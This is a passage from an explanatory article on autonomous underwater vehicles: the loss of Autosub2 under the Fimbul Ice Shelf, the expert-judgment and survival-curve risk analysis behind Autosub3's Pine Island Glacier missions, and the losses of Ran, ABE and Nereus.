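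Rajan also accepts part of the operators' case. One lesson from the space missions was that insisting on full autonomy from the start results in none. Developers should first automate an existing task, even crudely, and then move slowly to higher levels. Rajan also considers it essential to train users and win their support. T-REX's layers suit this approach because operators can give the system a broad goal or command a lower layer directly.

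Behaviour trees are a compromise between a script and a planner. A behaviour tree is a fixed diagram of conditions and actions that the software checks repeatedly, usually starting with the safety conditions. It can react to events, but only along branches that people have drawn. Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues from the National Oceanography Centre and Sweden's KTH proposed the method for AUVs in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018), largely because engineers can change one branch without redesigning the rest.

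Rajan, Py and Barreiro (2013) reported that MBARI regularly used T-REX, but developers stopped maintaining the version for general robotics, according to ROS, the open-source project that distributed it.

Scripts have also frustrated their users. The scripted controller on Sentry, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's deep-diving AUV, could not adapt, accept a new task during a dive or explain its errors. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) describes the planner built to replace it. The planner combines machine learning and quick reactions with explicit logical rules. Thierauf chose the rules so that people could understand, repeat and prove what the vehicle does.

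## Autosub under the ice: a loss, an inquiry and a priced risk

The National Oceanography Centre's Autosub2 was a larger predecessor of the Autosub that made contact a day late at Dotson in 2022. In February 2005 Autosub2 became the first AUV to take measurements successfully beneath an ice shelf, according to *Measurements under Fimbulisen using an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, but it was lost on its next mission there. Before the centre sent a new vehicle, Autosub3, beneath another Antarctic glacier, its engineers tried to calculate the chance of losing that one too, and its director had to decide how large a chance was acceptable.

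### Mission 383

Autosub2 was 6.7 metres long, weighed 3.6 tonnes and ran on up to 5,184 D-size batteries. Under ice, it navigated by using sound to measure its movement over the seabed and combining this with gyroscope readings, according to *Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) and investigations of the ice–ocean interface* (Dowdeswell, Evans and colleagues, 2017). The error was typically below 0.2 per cent of the distance travelled, or 200 metres after 100 km.

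It also had a simple rule for obstacles. If the echo sounder detected something less than 100 metres ahead and getting closer, or if there was less than 50 metres of water to operate in, the vehicle went back 1 km along its track. It then tried again up to 500 metres to one side, keeping further from the seabed and the ice.

On 16 February 2005, during mission 383, Autosub2 became trapped beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf, under 250 metres of ice and about 15 km from the shelf's seaward edge. It carried an emergency acoustic beacon that would drop on a 15-metre cable after a critical failure or a complete loss of power. The beacon chirped once a minute, and a ship up to 30 km away could locate it by timing the chirps from at least three places.

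The beacon and homing system gave the team a precise location, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*. But either a critical failure or a power loss releases the beacon, so the team could not tell from its signal which had happened.

The team knew where Autosub2 was but could not recover it. A tethered robot might reach an AUV a few hundred metres inside the ice front, but not one 15 km in. Engineers can melt a hole through an ice shelf with hot water, at great cost, but this one would have had to be wide enough for a 3.6-tonne vehicle. The team abandoned Autosub2, though the centre still hopes that the ice around it will one day break off as an iceberg, melt and release it.

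### An abort that leads to the ice

In open water, an AUV with a serious fault can float to the surface even without power, a working computer or navigation, because designers build it slightly lighter than the water it displaces. Autosub2 had 8 to 12 kg of spare buoyancy, so it had to keep moving to stay down and would rise if its motor stopped.

Beneath an ice shelf, the buoyancy that would bring the vehicle to the surface elsewhere pins it against the ice. Dropping a weight, the last resort on gliders, would only press it harder. A fault that would delay a crew by an afternoon in open water can therefore result in the loss of the vehicle under the ice.

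If the abort is switched off, a damaged vehicle might carry on under the ice until its batteries run out. It is better for the abort to turn the vehicle round and bring it out. The journey from 15 km inside the shelf takes about two and a half hours at 1.7 metres per second, and the motor, steering and navigation must work throughout. Such an abort can save a vehicle that has met an obstacle or lost a scientific instrument, but it is useless after a power failure.

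### The inquiry

Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, attributes the loss to a technical failure on the vehicle. The board of inquiry considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely causes. If an abort command was the cause, Autosub2 may still have had enough power to return.

The board also estimated where the fault originated:

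| Origin of the fault | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External causes | 1% |

These are expert judgments, since nobody could examine the wreck. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that the inquiry's experts met and had to agree on a single figure for each judgment, which can lead to groupthink. The broad ranking is probably more useful than the exact percentages. Because of that ranking, the board recommended particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring, where there were many places for a bad joint or a leak.

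The board accepted that the team had followed sound engineering practice. But the team had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk when making design decisions, which the board called "a major management weakness". The board recommended that the centre adopt a risk management strategy and analyse the vehicle's reliability before future campaigns.

### A limit set by the owner

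In the process the centre developed, the vehicle's "responsible owner", who for Autosub3 was the centre's director, first states an acceptable probability of loss. The scientists then list the missions they want, and the engineers estimate the probability of losing the vehicle on them. If the estimate is below the limit, the missions can go ahead. Otherwise, the team must reduce the risk or drop some missions.

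The limit comes from financial considerations, including the vehicle's purchase and running costs, its use to date, and the owner's appetite for risk. Griffiths and Trembanis do not list the value of the science among these factors.

Estimating the actual risk was harder. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports that Autosub3 had recorded 67 faults in 2,184 km by June 2008, or about one every 33 km. This was slightly worse than Autosub2's record, partly because many of the missions were severe tests meant to expose weaknesses. But Autosub3 had survived every fault, and most would have been harmless even under ice. The engineers needed to know which faults would have caused its loss there.

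### Ten experts and 63 faults

In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) asked ten AUV experts from outside Britain to read short descriptions of 63 faults and judge how likely each was to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Eight of them answered in the form used for the risk model, giving 1,863 judgments. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

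The authors combined the answers with a linear opinion pool, which is an average weighted by confidence:

P = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here p is an expert's estimate and w is that expert's confidence. In one incident, a homing failure sent Autosub3 off in an uncontrolled direction until the crew stopped it with an acoustic command. For the same incident under an ice shelf, the eight experts gave these answers, listed from the highest estimate to the lowest:

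| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Confidence | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The weighted sum is 9.43 and the weights add up to 21, so the pooled estimate is 0.45, although the report prints 0.48. The experts disagreed widely, with one 90 per cent sure that the vehicle would be lost and another 99 per cent sure that it would not. In open water, the pooled estimate for the same incident was only 0.02.

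A logarithmic pool, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, gave 0.24 for this incident under an ice shelf. Brito and colleagues rejected that method because a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. In open water, this would have happened with 35 of the 63 faults.

The pooled estimates for all the faults show how much the surroundings matter:

| Environment | Median chance of loss | Exceeded by the worst 5% of faults |
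|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Coastal water | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| Sea ice | 8.8% | 36% |
| Ice shelf | 17% | 75% |

One of the worst faults under an ice shelf involved the jack-in-the-box, a float on a line that Autosub3 was meant to release at the surface so that the crew could recover the vehicle. On one mission the line came out and jammed the propeller. Experts who generally gave low estimates put the chance of loss at 98 per cent, and the others put it at 83 per cent.

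### From faults to distance

A list of dangerous faults does not give the risk of a 60 km mission. For that, the authors adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the method used to calculate how long gliders survive. The ordinary version counts each failure as a loss or not a loss. Autosub3 had never been lost, so that version would have given it a 100 per cent chance of survival at any distance. The adapted version counts a fault as a fraction of a loss:

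S(r) = (1 − P₁/n₁) × (1 − P₂/n₂) × …

S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r. The product includes every fault that occurred before that distance. P is the pooled chance that the fault causes a loss, and n is the number of missions still under way when it occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten missions produced three faults:

| Distance | Missions still under way | Chance that the fault causes a loss | Factor | Survival so far |
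|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 96% |
| 20 km | 8 | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 90% |
| 90 km | 4 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 85.5% |

A vehicle that goes straight under the ice for 100 km has a 14.5 per cent chance of being lost. Now suppose that it first covers 25 km in open water beside the ship. The faults at 5 and 20 km would appear while the crew could still recover it. If it passes this stretch, its chance of being lost by 100 km is

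(F(100) − F(25)) / (1 − F(25)) = (0.145 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 5%

where F is the chance of loss up to that distance, or 1 − S. The monitored stretch does not make the vehicle more reliable, but it moves the early faults to a place where they are less likely to be fatal.

Autosub3's survival curve had this shape. On the lower estimates, the chance of survival under an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km, then by only 2 points in the next 70 km. This early drop is plausible if the inquiry was right about Autosub2, since a bad joint or a maintenance mistake may well show up soon after launch.

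The method works only for faults that the crew can notice from the ship. It also doesn't cover dangers that exist only under ice, because all the recorded faults came from open-water missions.

### Four estimates that matched four limits

The centre wanted to send Autosub3 beneath Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica to find out why the glacier was thinning. Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, the lead scientist, asked for at least three missions of 60 km under the ice shelf, and ideally three more of 120 km. If there was sea ice in front of the glacier, the vehicle would also have to pass beneath 30 km of it.

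| Missions under the ice shelf | Sea ice in front | Chance of loss before changes | Director's limit | Monitored distance chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 60 km | No | 26–56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Three of 60 km | Yes | 40–81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Three of 60 km, three of 120 km | No | 53–86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Three of 60 km, three of 120 km | Yes | 64–96% | 23% | 48 km |

With the changes, the estimated risks were 10, 17, 20 and 23 per cent, and the director accepted them. Each estimate equalled the limit the director had already set, because Brito and colleagues chose the monitored distances to bring it down to that limit.

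Every original estimate was well above the limits, so the limits were a real constraint. The engineers redesigned a faulty steering actuator, planned to keep recovery lines away from the propeller, and added the monitored stretch. They might have made fewer of these changes without a limit.

But the centre also treated the limit as a target. With 48 km of monitoring before every mission, the estimated risk for the easiest set would have fallen from 10 to 3.5 per cent. Brito and colleagues considered this an unnecessary use of ship time. The extra 20 km would have taken a little over three hours per mission, so the centre accepted nearly three times the risk to save that time. That may have been reasonable, since time on an icebreaker is expensive, but a limit on acceptable risk cannot settle the question because it does not compare the cost of those hours with the value of the vehicle.

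The limit also rose with the number and difficulty of the missions, so a more dangerous campaign could have a higher limit.

The estimates were less cautious than the size of the panel suggests. Brito and colleagues divided the experts into optimists and pessimists and used only the optimists' figures to calculate the effect of the changes. For the ice shelf, only two of the eight experts were optimists, and the report's text and table differ on who one of them was. The abstract gives the four results but omits the fact that they rest on the optimists' figures alone. The calculation also removed the redesigned actuator's faults from the record and assumed that the vehicle would complete further missions without a fault before going under the ice.

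### Pine Island Glacier, January 2009

The bay had no sea ice when the team arrived, which was unusual, so they began with the 60 km missions. *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity* (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012) describes the routine. Each mission started with five hours in open water, when the crew could follow the vehicle and send it an abort signal. They lost all contact once it was more than 5 km beneath the ice. The ship then left to do other work and returned to the meeting point at the programmed time.

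The first three missions went as planned. On the fourth, mission 431, Autosub3 was to travel 60 km into the cavity, 100 metres above the seabed, and turn back there, or earlier if it had to avoid a collision. About 55 km in, it entered a large crevasse in the underside of the ice, and its collision avoidance failed. It hit the ice, damaging its nose, the plumbing of a water sensor and a connector for its acoustic telemetry.

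The software then ended the mission early by sending the damaged vehicle to the meeting point in open water, which it reached. If the abort had only stopped the motor, the vehicle would have stayed in the crevasse, where no one could have rescued it.

The mission had also revealed a 300-metre-high ridge on the seabed that partly blocked warm water from reaching the inner cavity. The scientists asked for two more missions to map it. The crew could replace the damaged parts, but the centre had to decide whether to risk the vehicle again.

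Three of its own experts, including Griffiths, judged that a collision like this had a 58 per cent chance of causing a loss. Brito and Griffiths added that judgment to the fault record and fitted a smooth survival curve to it:

S(r) = exp[−(r / 3055)^0.5716]

They used a smooth curve because the Kaplan–Meier curve falls in steps and shows no risk between recorded faults. They estimated the risk at about 5 per cent for each mission and 9 per cent for both, assuming 100 km under the ice and 48 km of monitoring. The director authorised the missions.

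The curve gives 5 per cent only if the 48 monitored kilometres are part of the 100. If the vehicle covers 48 km beside the ship and then another 100 km under the ice, the same curve gives 8 per cent per mission, or about 15 per cent for both. Even 15 per cent is below the 20 per cent the director had accepted for the whole campaign, so it might not have changed the decision.

The vehicle also may not have completed the monitored distance. At 1.7 metres per second it travels about 31 km in five hours. The team may have counted the 27 km test run the vehicle made after the repairs.

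For the two new missions, the team changed the rule for turning back. The vehicle would turn at a set position, or earlier if the gap between the seabed and the ice became too small, rather than continue until an obstacle stopped it. It would also navigate by the seabed in both directions. On mission 433 it turned back 55 km in, when the gap reached the minimum setting. A minimum gap is a better abort trigger under ice than an obstacle, because the vehicle turns back while everything it needs for the return journey still works.

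On 31 January the crew learned from a range and a bearing on a laptop screen that Autosub3 was back from its last mission (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009, *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*). Over six missions it had spent 94 hours and travelled 510 km beneath the ice. McPhail said the discovery of the ridge "could not easily have been made using any other current technology" (National Oceanography Centre, 2010).

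The vehicle's return is weak evidence of whether the risk estimates were right. A campaign with a 20 per cent chance of loss usually ends well, but half of those with a 50 per cent chance do too. The collision, the campaign's most serious incident, is more informative because it resulted from the shape of the ice, which testing in open water could not have revealed.

### Can experts estimate such a risk?

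Critics had objected that the centre's earlier calculations used the history of a single vehicle. Griffiths and Trembanis replied that a thorough study of one vehicle's faults over its whole life is still worthwhile. There was also little other data to use. The experts were told that only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf before Autosub3, and that both had been lost.

Another objection was that Griffiths, who worked closely with the Autosub team, had judged the faults alone. The reply was that the engineers ran the trials and Griffiths assessed the results separately. Trembanis even considered the close contact a strength. But the reply conceded that the process had been only partly formal, and the outside panel was recruited in response.

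The panel's estimates raised the monitoring distance to about 50 km for the most demanding missions, from the 25 km that Griffiths's own estimates had suggested would be enough. Their estimates of the overall risk were closer. For the easiest set of missions, before any changes, Griffiths had put the chance of loss at 33 to 48 per cent, and the panel put it at 26 to 56 per cent.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the panel was not fully independent. Griffiths wrote the fault descriptions that the experts read, and one expert based several answers on a graph from Griffiths's earlier work.

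Some of the experts also misread the questions. In one case, the crew had found a rough motor bearing before launch and replaced it. Two experts still gave it a very high chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, because they assumed nobody had noticed it until the mission was under way. Brito and colleagues listed 16 recommendations for correcting or completing the answers, and expected the revisions to lower the estimates. But they had queried only unusually high ratings, so they would not have caught an answer that was too low because an expert had overlooked a danger. The estimates for Pine Island used the original answers.

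Statisticians also disagree about whether a personal degree of belief counts as a probability. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* cites the view that this dispute does not arise when people collect such judgments for practical use. It adds that counting losses suits large numbers of identical machines but does not show how a particular fault and environment combine to cause a loss. These are good reasons to ask experts when there is no better evidence, but they do not show that their judgments are accurate.

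The same paper acknowledges that formally surveying experts takes a lot of time. It proposes a network of linked probabilities that adjusts existing judgments for new conditions, such as thicker sea ice or a ship less able to break it. By then, the centre had used its risk process again, in 2013, to support a decision to send Autosub3 back beneath Pine Island Glacier.

Another weakness of the Pine Island estimates is that they assumed repairs had completely cured the actuator's faults, which removed some of the most dangerous entries from the record. Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that decisions about autonomous vehicles in extreme environments depend heavily on whether experts can tell that a repair will work, and that earlier research had not examined how reliable those judgments are.

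## Ran, ABE and Nereus: vehicles that did not come back

The experts who judged Autosub3's risks had descriptions of 63 faults because the vehicle survived them all. When a vehicle disappears, its own record of the fault usually disappears too. The University of Gothenburg lost its AUV Ran under Antarctic ice in 2024. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) lost two vehicles in deep open water, ABE in 2010 and Nereus in 2014. The three losses left very different amounts of evidence.

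### From the seabed up to the ice

Ran was a Hugin, a type of AUV built by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Ran*, the vehicle could travel up to 300 km on a dive of up to 36 hours, but could exchange acoustic messages with a ship only within 2 to 3 km.

In early 2022 the team sent Ran beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf, where the ice is about 350 metres thick. Ran travelled more than 1,000 km in 27 days and went up to 17 km under the ice, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a US-UK research programme. The 27 days must be the length of the whole campaign, because no dive could last more than a day and a half.

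The team first used satellite pictures of the ice front and icebergs to find safe places to launch and recover Ran (Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues, 2024, *Swirls and scoops*). They began with the easier dives, three missions close to the seabed and far below the ice, during which a long-range sonar roughly measured the depth of the ice base. The team used those measurements to plan four missions close to the ice, which mapped 140 square kilometres of its underside.

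Ran's navigation determined the route. Like Autosub2, the vehicle combined motion sensors with sound bounced off a solid surface, which for Ran worked only within 100 metres of the seabed or the ice. For the mapping missions, the team therefore programmed these steps in advance:

1. Dive straight to the seabed in open water.
2. Follow the seabed into the cavity beneath the ice.
3. Climb to the ice and survey it.
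4. Return to the seabed and follow it out.
5. Surface in open water for recovery.

During the climb and the return dive, Ran was briefly out of range of both the seabed and the ice. If the seabed is 800 metres below the ice, the middle 600 metres are out of range. At a 45-degree angle, Ran travels about 850 metres to cross that gap, which takes seven minutes at its cruising speed of 4 knots.

Ran's navigation error was normally less than 0.08 per cent of the distance travelled, or under 80 metres after 100 km. But the sonar sometimes lost the ice when Ran passed under a fracture, and position errors then reached 300 metres. The researchers later reduced these errors, partly by using GPS fixes from before and after the dive. An error of 300 metres could matter a great deal near a wall of ice, though it would hardly matter at a meeting point in open water.

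### An empty meeting point

The team returned in January 2024 on the South Korean icebreaker Araon. After several successful dives, Ran failed to appear at its programmed meeting point. The ship broke off its journey home, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, compared the search to looking for a needle "without even knowing where the haystack is". The helicopters and drones could have found Ran only if it had reached open water. From the ice front, Ran's ordinary acoustic link would have covered only the outermost few kilometres of the cavity. Autosub2's team at least had a beacon that showed where their vehicle was.

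Sources disagree about where and when Ran was lost. The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* (2024) links the loss to Thwaites Glacier, and Ocean Robotics Planet's *Issue 41* has Thwaites in the headline but Dotson in the text. The university's first statement mentions only Thwaites. The best evidence is a statement from the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, in which Wåhlin says Ran is "very likely still deep under Dotson Ice Shelf", the target of its last mission. That statement dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but later university pages say January.

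The university and the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration both called the dive on which Ran disappeared the last one planned for the expedition. According to a later release from the collaboration, the team had repeated only one of its Dotson dives before then. Both accounts can be true if most of the earlier dives were at Thwaites.

Wåhlin suspects that Ran got into trouble and something then kept it from getting out. The 2022 campaign suggests some possibilities. Ran may have entered a fracture and become stuck, as Autosub3 nearly did at Pine Island. It may have lost track of the ice, miscalculated its position and missed the way out. Or a leak, a power failure or a software fault may have stopped the motor, in which case Ran probably floated up against the ice.

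The team cannot confirm any of these explanations, because in each case the evidence would be the same: Ran did not arrive at the meeting point. The records that could distinguish them are in Ran's memory, under the ice. The team presumably still has a copy of the mission file, so it can check the route for mistakes. But a simulation of that route can include only the ice that the team knew about.

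Other vehicles have spent far longer beneath Dotson and returned. *Stochastic Guidance of Buoyancy Controlled Vehicles under Ice Shelves using Ocean Currents* (2024) reports that all four drifting floats from the University of Washington's campaign came out after several months. They periodically bumped against the seabed and the ice to measure the water depth, so contact with the ice was routine. Four floats are too few to show that drifting is safer, and a float cannot map a chosen area as Ran did.

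### Ran II

The University of Gothenburg is replacing Ran with another Hugin, Ran II, using insurance money and donations. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* gives a delivery date of winter 2026/2027 and lists two improvements, better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies". Kongsberg describes the upgrades in similar terms but doesn't explain what the new software would do in an emergency. Both improvements make sense for work under ice, but nobody can say whether they would have saved Ran, because the cause of its failure is unknown.

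Evertiq's *Ny undervattensrobot ska kartlägga Antarktis glaciärer* (2026) reported in November on the six-year project that will use Ran II. The European Research Council is providing about 154 million kronor, of which 56 million goes to Gothenburg. The researchers want to find out why Antarctica's floating glaciers weaken and collapse, and they plan icebreaker expeditions in 2028 and 2030. One target is the 400 km long Riiser-Larsen Ice Shelf in East Antarctica.

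### ABE: two transponders fall silent

WHOI first launched ABE, the Autonomous Benthic Explorer, in 1995. WHOI had retired it by March 2010 but brought it back for an expedition off Chile because its successor, Sentry, was in use elsewhere.

ABE began its 222nd dive on the night of 4 March. It reached the seabed about 3,000 metres down, released the weights that had helped it descend, and levelled off to check its buoyancy. Then the ship stopped receiving signals from both of ABE's transponders, which answer the ship's acoustic signals. The crew looked for ABE's strobe lights and tried to reach it by radio, but found nothing, according to WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010).

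The team suspected that one of ABE's hollow glass buoyancy spheres had imploded. When a sphere breaks, the water rushing in releases an energy of roughly

E = P × V

where P is the water pressure and V is the volume of the sphere. At 3,000 metres the pressure is about 30 million pascals, so each litre of empty space releases 30,000 joules, as much as 7 grams of TNT. WHOI believed that the first implosion would have set off all the other spheres and destroyed the equipment for contacting the ship and returning to the surface.

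An implosion fits the facts well because it would have disabled both transponders and all of ABE's independent systems for returning to the surface at once. A power failure might also have silenced the transponders, but at least one of the return systems should then have worked. Without any wreckage, however, the implosion is only inferred from the loss of signals and ABE's failure to surface.

### Nereus: a live link to the last second

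Nereus could work on its own or under live control through a thin optical fibre. On its last expedition, to the Kermadec Trench near New Zealand, WHOI used it only under live control. Pilots on the ship were watching pictures from its cameras when they lost contact with the vehicle, which was at a depth of 9,990 metres.

The table combines the dive log published by UNOLS, which coordinates the US academic research fleet, with the expedition leader's account in WHOI's *FAQ* (2014).

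| Local time, 10 May 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:02 | All five camera feeds go black, and the last acoustic signal arrives |
| From 01:02 | The crew repeatedly sends abort codes by sound, turns the ship and stops its propellers, but gets no reply |
| About 01:30 | A burn wire should release the weights and start the ascent |
| 07:30 | Nereus is due at the surface but does not appear |
| 13:46 | The crew sees white debris in the water |
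| 14:00 | Nereus would have been due if a second burn wire, set for six hours, had released the weights |

The crew were not alarmed at first when the screens went black, because the fibre sometimes broke by accident and they cut it on purpose at the end of every dive. Losing the acoustic link as well was unusual, but they still knew where Nereus had been and how fast it should rise, so they moved the ship clear and waited, according to Scientific American's *To Hades and Back*.

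At about the time contact ended, a team member below deck heard two loud, echoing sounds and then a burst of smaller ones like popcorn, lasting five to ten seconds in all. Nobody connected the sounds with Nereus until the debris surfaced almost 13 hours later.

The abort codes could not have helped. They were commands to drop Nereus's weights, which the burn wires would have done anyway, as they had on 75 earlier dives. The command and the timers were separate ways to start the ascent, but both worked only if the vehicle still had enough buoyancy, and the hollow parts that provided it had probably just collapsed. At that depth, each litre of empty space releases about 110,000 joules when it collapses, nearly four times as much as at ABE's depth.

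### The failure analysis

The debris included pieces from inside the hulls, which made an implosion by far the most likely explanation, but it did not show which part had failed first. Pratt (*R.I.P. Nereus*, 2014) points to one or more of the ceramic buoyancy spheres. The Hindu, drawing on a report in Nature, names a ceramic vessel that housed components. Engineers had designed the spheres to withstand the pressure at the bottom of the deepest trench (WHOI, *Floating Without Imploding*).

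UNOLS slides from December 2014 describe three reviews. WHOI engineers led a failure analysis of the vehicle's design and dive history. They drew up a tree of possible causes, concentrated on the parts that could implode, and assigned each cause a probability. An earlier outline sorted the causes into design, manufacture, maintenance, operation and external events, the same five groups the Autosub2 inquiry used. The second review was internal and covered technical problems and management. In the third, an outside reviewer examined planning, communication and culture.

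The slides do not include the probabilities. In December 2015, Engadget's *Deep-ocean diving robot Nereus is gone and won't be replaced* (2015) still described the cause as unknown and said that no other robot could go down to look for the debris. WHOI decided to spend the insurance money on several lower-risk projects instead of a replacement, according to Physics Today's *Destroyed deep-sea exploration vehicle will not be replaced* (2015).

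### How much a silent loss can teach

| Vehicle | Last known moment | Recovered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran | Early in the dive, near the ship | Nothing | Cause unknown |
| ABE | Levelling off near the seabed | Nothing | Implosion suspected |
| Nereus | Lifting off the seabed, on live video | Floating fragments | Implosion very likely, but the first part to fail uncertain |

Bayes' rule shows why the fragments mattered so much:

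P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers expected 40 per cent of vehicles lost under ice to have been trapped, 35 per cent to have broken down and 25 per cent to have lost their way. All three causes lead to silence, so P(evidence | cause) is 1 for each. The engineers' estimates should therefore stay the same after a loss, because the silence doesn't help them tell which cause was responsible.

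A few pieces of debris can be more useful for explaining a loss than a long discussion among experts. Suppose experts give an implosion in deep water a 20 per cent chance and all other causes 80 per cent. If fragments from inside the hull float up after 90 per cent of implosions but only 1 per cent of other losses, finding some raises the probability of an implosion to 96 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.188).

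When a vehicle disappears without a signal, the loss still counts in the statistics, and a review can find weak management even if the wreck is never recovered, as the Autosub2 inquiry did. But engineers learn very little from it about whether to choose a stronger hull or a better battery.

### Getting the record out before the vehicle

One remedy is for the vehicle to send short status messages by sound during the dive. At 100 bits per second, a 32-byte message with the time, position, battery charge and any fault codes takes less than three seconds. Such messages would probably show whether a vehicle had lost power gradually or stopped without warning. By late 2014, according to UNOLS, WHOI had given Sentry's operators a new display of the vehicle's status, communications and track. Messages from Ran would not have reached the ship from 17 km inside the cavity, about six times the range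 of its acoustic link.

A second vehicle could collect the data instead. *Issue 41* of Ocean Robotics Planet reports that Britain's National Oceanography Centre is starting to use gliders to retrieve data from deep-sea instruments. It also describes underwater docks where an AUV can recharge and send its data by light, which is much faster than sound but works only over tens of metres. A dock on the seabed beneath an ice shelf could preserve the log of every completed stage, but someone would have to install it, and any vehicle sent to fetch the data would also have to travel under the ice.

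WHOI developed Nereid UI for work under ice. A light optical fibre allows live control of the vehicle up to 20 km from the ship, slightly farther than Ran went in 2022. Such a link can provide video and measurements up to the last second, as it did on Nereus, even if nobody can save the vehicle. The fibre can break, so Nereid UI still needs a way to return by itself.

Published fault records, such as Autosub3's fault history and the European glider study, let other teams learn from problems they had not met. But detailed fault logs come mostly from vehicles that returned, so faults that destroy a vehicle at once are the least likely to appear in them. A team that relies only on these logs will tend to underestimate such faults.
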